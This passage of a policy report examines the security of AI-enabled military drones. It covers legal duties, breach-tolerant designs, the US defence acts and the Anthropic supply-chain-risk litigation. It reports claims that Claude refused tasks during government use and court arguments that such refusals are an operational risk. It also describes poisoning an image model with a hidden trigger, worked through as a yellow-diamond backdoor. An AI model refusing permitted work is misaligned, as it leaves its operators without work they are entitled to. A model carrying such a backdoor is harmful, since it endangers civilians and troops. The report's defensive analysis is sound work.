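The hacking record supports limits on use more than it supports a ban on every AI-enabled weapon or quick fielding everywhere. A ban would require evidence that the risk is too high even for an unarmed drone, and quick fielding would require some assurance that the risk is low, but the record provides neither.

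### Whether the law already requires secure weapons

No treaty explicitly requires states to protect their weapons from hackers. Lawyers who think this duty already exists derive it from more general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

The most promising rule is Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, notes a dispute over whether the duty also binds states outside the Protocol as customary law, the unwritten law that follows from the consistent practice of states.

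It is debatable whether even states that have joined must cover hacking in the review. A reviewer normally asks how the weapon will behave in its expected use, which does not include an enemy taking control of it. According to *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, states need not foresee every possible misuse, but they must be more diligent when a system can learn, because what it learns may be unpredictable.

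A known flaw strengthens the case for a duty. International law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. If reviewers found that anyone nearby could change the armed drone's target with a factory password, the state could hardly claim that it could direct the weapon. An unknown flaw in the radio chip would be different, since no reasonable review would have found it.

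The German research institute GIGA is harsher, arguing that machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably in use, which makes any review before deployment meaningless. This would be a strong objection to a weapon that kept learning in the field, but the armed drone's weights stay fixed between updates, so a lawyer can review each version. In practice, though, new versions may arrive every month, and each review may take longer than that.

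The rules on precautions are another possible source. Commanders who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. If they had reason to believe that an intruder had altered the target list, they could not simply rely on it. Defenders must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* describes this as a duty of conduct, so a state fulfils it by making a proper effort, even if the effort fails. The duty protects civilians, so it would require better security for a drone only where a compromise might endanger them.

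A state could therefore lose control of its drones to a skilled intruder without breaking these rules, if it had done what was feasible. A state that had ignored its own testers' warnings would find it much harder to defend its conduct.

*Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a 2021 thesis from Leiden University, quotes a guiding principle that the UN expert group adopted in 2019. Under this principle, states should consider cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing when they develop or acquire weapons based on new technology in this field. The principle is not binding, and a state could satisfy its wording by considering the risk and then accepting it. The thesis recommends common definitions, more transparency and mandatory standards for states.

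Al-Monitor reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules and argued that existing law was enough, while other states wanted to close gaps in accountability.<br>

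## Design and procurement that assume a breach

An army that assumes its weapons can be compromised can still limit the damage an intruder could do. Signatures, strong logins and careful choice of suppliers lower p, the chance of a compromise, while other measures lower h, the harm that follows. If a better design cuts the harm from 99 times the weapon's benefit to nine times, the highest acceptable p under the formula for fielding a weapon rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, even though the attacker's chance of getting in has not changed.

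Engineers also have better evidence about the harm a breach could do than about the chance of one. Nobody knows how likely a foreign intelligence service is to get into a particular cloud service, but a test team can start with access to one compartment of a drone's software and find out what else it can reach.

### Limits built into the drone

The most useful measure is to separate the model from the weapon. In the armed drone described earlier, the same flight software receives the model's output and controls the weapon. A safer design gives the weapon its own small computer, a release controller, with no connection to the model. The controller accepts only orders signed by the operator's separate device. An intruder who controls the model can then put false labels on the operator's screen but cannot drop anything. HACMS similarly kept a hostile vision program away from the flight controls.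 The separation requires an extra chip and adds a short delay before each attack. It does not help if the operator believes a false label, and it is impossible in a fully autonomous drone, where the model's output is in effect the order.

The release controller can also enforce limits on where and when the drone attacks. Before take-off, the crew loads a signed file with a permitted area A, a start time t₁, an end time t₂ and a maximum number of releases n. If x is the drone's position, t the time and k the number of weapons already released, the controller obeys a valid order only when

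x ∈ A, t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and k < n

Engineers could verify a program this simple, and no change to the model can loosen the limits. But the weapon lands some distance from the drone, and an intruder might have falsified the target position that the model gives the controller. It is therefore safer for the controller to require the drone to be at least as far inside the boundary as the weapon can travel. If the area measures 4 by 3 km and the weapon can land up to 300 m away, the drone may release it only inside a rectangle of 3.4 by 2.4 km, about two-thirds of the permitted area. Commanders also cannot use the drone against a target that appears outside the permitted area or after the permitted time. The limits fail if an officer draws the wrong area or an enemy forges the satellite signals that give the drone its position, and they do not protect a hospital inside the area.

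Staged updates limit how many drones install a bad version before anyone notices. The army loads a new model onto 10 drones, waits, moves on to 100, and only then updates the rest. Each drone keeps the previous version in protected memory so that a crew can restore it, a step called a rollback. If a faulty model makes an obvious mistake on 5 per cent of flights and the first 10 drones fly four times each, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. These flights cannot reveal a mistake that appears only when a particular mark is in view if nobody has painted that mark yet.

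Staging also delays genuine repairs. Rollback is risky too, because an attacker who can return a drone to an old software version brings back that version's known flaws. The drone should therefore accept a rollback only with a fresh signature from its owner, and never to a version the owner has withdrawn.

Running different software on different drones prevents one update from reaching all of them, but it can raise the chance of losing part of the fleet. Suppose two suppliers each provide the model for 500 of an army's 1,000 drones, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of delivering a malicious update. The chance of losing the whole fleet is 0.01 per cent, down from 1 per cent with a single supplier. But the chance of losing at least half of it rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, because attackers now have two suppliers to target. Using two models is much safer for an army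 that needs 400 working drones, but riskier for one that needs 900.

The army also has to pay for two models, two sets of tests and two sets of repairs. The models may still not be independent, since both suppliers could have started from the same public model or bought labels from the same contractor. Someone would have to inspect both supply chains before claiming that the two halves of the fleet will fail separately.

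Finally, the drone can enter a safe state, in which it can do little harm, when two checks disagree. It might compare the camera model's label with a heat sensor's reading, or its satellite position with the estimate from its own movements, and lock the weapon if they do not match. An attacker then has to fool both checks. But sensors can also disagree when no one has interfered with them. If this happens on 3 per cent of genuine targets, a drone that examines 10 such targets per mission will lock its weapon at least once on about 26 per cent of missions. An enemy who learns that a mismatch locks the weapon can also cause one on purpose, for instance with a heated decoy.

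A safe state is also hard to define. A drone that flies home is harmless, but if it lands where it is, the enemy may recover its model weights. A missile defense system has no safe state, because doing nothing lets the incoming missile through.

### One malicious update

Suppose an intruder on the cloud service alters one supplier's model so that it labels any vehicle with a yellow diamond on its roof as a tank. The supplier signs the file without knowing it has been altered. Months later, an enemy agent paints yellow diamonds on the army's own lorries, and the drones' cameras pick up 200 of them. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to these 200 potential mistakes at each of the drone's protections.

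| Protection | What happens | Mistakes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The drones accept the update because the supplier signed it | 200 |
| Staged update | The trial flights never pass a yellow diamond | 200 |
| Different software | Drones with the other model see half of the lorries and label them correctly | 100 |
| Area and time limits | 70 of the lorries are outside the permitted area | 30 |
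| Second sensor | It contradicts the label in half of the remaining cases, and the weapon locks | 15 |
| Model kept away from the weapon | The drone has to ask the operator, who rejects four out of five | 3 |

Three wrong attacks are far better than 200, but the multiplication assumes that the protections fail independently. Haze that hides a lorry's shape from the operator may also blur the heat sensor's picture. If the operator rejected only half of the last 15 lorries, seven or eight would be hit. A rollback would protect the rest if somebody suspected the model after the first mistake instead of blaming the operator.

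The result is much worse if the intruder instead makes the model label vehicles marked with a diamond as ambulances. The enemy can then paint diamonds on its tanks, and half of the fleet will stop reporting them. The release controller, the area limits and the operator can all prevent an attack, but none of them can make a drone report a tank that its model has labelled an ambulance. The second sensor might, if the designers also use it to check objects that the model labels harmless. Otherwise, only the drones with the other supplier's model will still report the tanks. These designs therefore protect civilians and friendly troops better than they protect the army's ability to fight.

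### Lists of components

The army has to know which weapons contain a bad component before it can roll it back or replace it. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product, normally listing their names, versions and suppliers. Its value became clear in December 2021, when a serious flaw emerged in Log4j, a free software library that records what a program does. Many organisations spent weeks searching for Log4j because they had no list of the products that used it.

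An inventory for the drone would need entries that an inventory of ordinary software does not have. It should list the model the supplier started from, the image collections and who labelled them, the tool that compressed the weights, and a digest of the finished file. If the labelling contractor later turned out to have employed a spy, the army could find every version trained on that contractor's work. Without these records, it might have to withdraw every model it owned.

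An inventory does not show that any of the components is safe. A list could have correctly named the compromised versions of SolarWinds' Orion and XZ Utils without revealing the back doors in them. Suppose the drone has 400 components and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent, and listing them does not change that. The list only helps the army find a bad component faster once somebody has identified it as bad. An enemy who steals the list can also use it to look up which of the drone's parts have known flaws.

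### The American defence acts

The main US rules on the security of military AI are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for AI across the Defense Department. The policy must address threats that include model tampering, model theft and malicious model files, and set standards for testing and monitoring. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI the department buys and new contract rules that oblige suppliers to follow it. The framework covers training data and weights as well as code, and addresses risks including data poisoning and disloyal employees.

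| Section | What the Pentagon has to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 (180 days after enactment) |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework and contract rules | None |

All three deadlines have passed. The report and the update go to congressional committees. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish them or sets a penalty for lateness, so the public may not learn whether they arrived on time or what they contain. The report should be revealing if it is published, because it has to assess the risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software. The personal Claude account that a contractor allegedly connected to a Pentagon network would be an example of unauthorised software.

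Both sections mostly cover keeping attackers out or detecting them. They mention resilience and continuous monitoring, but not separating a model from a weapon, staged updates or rollback. The Pentagon could add such measures to the framework, since Congress wants it to be proportional to the risk. But Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. With the Pentagon trying to field new models within 30 days, an official could use that requirement to justify a weak rule.

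Section 1532 bans AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer and from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. The ban addresses foreign control but would not protect against an intruder at an American supplier. It is also hard to enforce without inventories, because a drone maker can download a free model, retrain it and sell it under a new name.

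Two provisions in the same summary could matter more for weapons. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including security requirements and test procedures. Section 1507 requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams, which is some protection after the cuts at the Pentagon's test office.

Congress had not passed the act for fiscal 2027 by mid-November 2026, so it had not added anything. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with little time left before Democrats took control of both chambers. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House and Senate versions both included provisions on the armed forces' right to repair their equipment, but that the chairman of the House Armed Services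 Committee doubted major reforms would survive. Depending on the wording, such a right could help a drone unit restore an older version of its software without waiting for the manufacturer.

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500. If Congress provides the money, the department could order a great many drones before the Section 1513 security framework exists.

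### Certified contractors

Congress wants the AI framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defence contractors to show that they protect certain kinds of sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) traces CMMC to the defence act for fiscal 2020 and notes that the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would reach contracts in about 2031.

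GAO found that the Pentagon's plans to introduce CMMC over three years fully addressed six of the seven elements of a good strategy. They did not fully address the seventh, which covers outside factors that could make the programme fail. The Pentagon relies on private firms to assess its contractors, but it had not documented what it would do if there were too few of these firms. It might then have to delay contracts or accept unassessed suppliers. In March, Setty (2026), in *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk*, reported the broader criticism that the department had not done enough to examine whether its hundreds of thousands of contractors follow cybersecurity requirements.

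Even if every company that needed a CMMC certificate had one, a drone maker could still deliver a model with a backdoor from its labelling contractor, because CMMC concerns how a company protects data on its own systems. Certification would make some intrusions harder, including the theft of model weights, but it would not show that the weapon itself is secure.

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to replace one-off security accreditation with its Secure by Design policy, under which the people running a project are responsible for its security risks until the system leaves service. This suits a drone whose AI model changes every month, because last year's certificate is weak evidence that this month's version is secure. However, project leaders must judge the risks in their own projects while under pressure to deliver on time. An outside assessor is free of that pressure, so Secure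 by Design and accreditation would work better together.

### "Supply-chain risk" as a legal label

In March 2026, after the dispute over Anthropic's limits on Claude, Hegseth used two statutes to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A difference in their wording has so far decided the litigation. Section 3252, which applies to national security systems, including equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

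The Pentagon's case began with a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the armed forces would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. A commander could reasonably object to a weapon that needed its supplier's permission during a battle.

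The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its limits on use were only contract terms, which it had no technical means to enforce. Claude also does not receive small updates, as ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

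The government then narrowed its argument. A week after telling the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later called the threat "model poisoning". This is a real technical concern, because tests on ordinary prompts could miss a hidden trigger, as they could in the drone's image model. But it applies to every supplier of large models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. Excluding one company reduces the danger only if that company is more likely than its replacements to sabotage its product.

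The judge, Rita Lin, found no basis for thinking so. She ruled that Section 3252 covers covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also found that the Pentagon had not seriously considered milder measures, though the statute requires it to. The government conceded that Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no basis in law. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier through normal purchasing.

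On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under FASCSA. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused a task during an operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at another agency. The California ruling identifies that agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users, and says that Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The dissenting judge believed FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

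Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply new versions. Almost any AI company fits that description. The refusals are a stronger argument, because training can make a model refuse a lawful order even if its maker never changes it again. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it installs a model, but it cannot test every order a commander might give.

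The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives a good summary of the Pentagon's broader case, which is that a supplier able to withhold or restrict important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Starlink's role in Ukraine supports this. Anthropic replies that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both points can be true. The Pentagon needs suppliers whose products it can use in a war, but a company that states its limits openly, unlike a saboteur, gives the buyer time to go elsewhere. If the government treats the two alike, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do.

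Neither ruling has ended the dispute. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

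National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to identify their direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology before they certify anything to the Pentagon. A component inventory would show whether a drone maker's product contains Claude, but not whether any of its programmers had used Claude to write the flight software, because the finished code looks like any other code.
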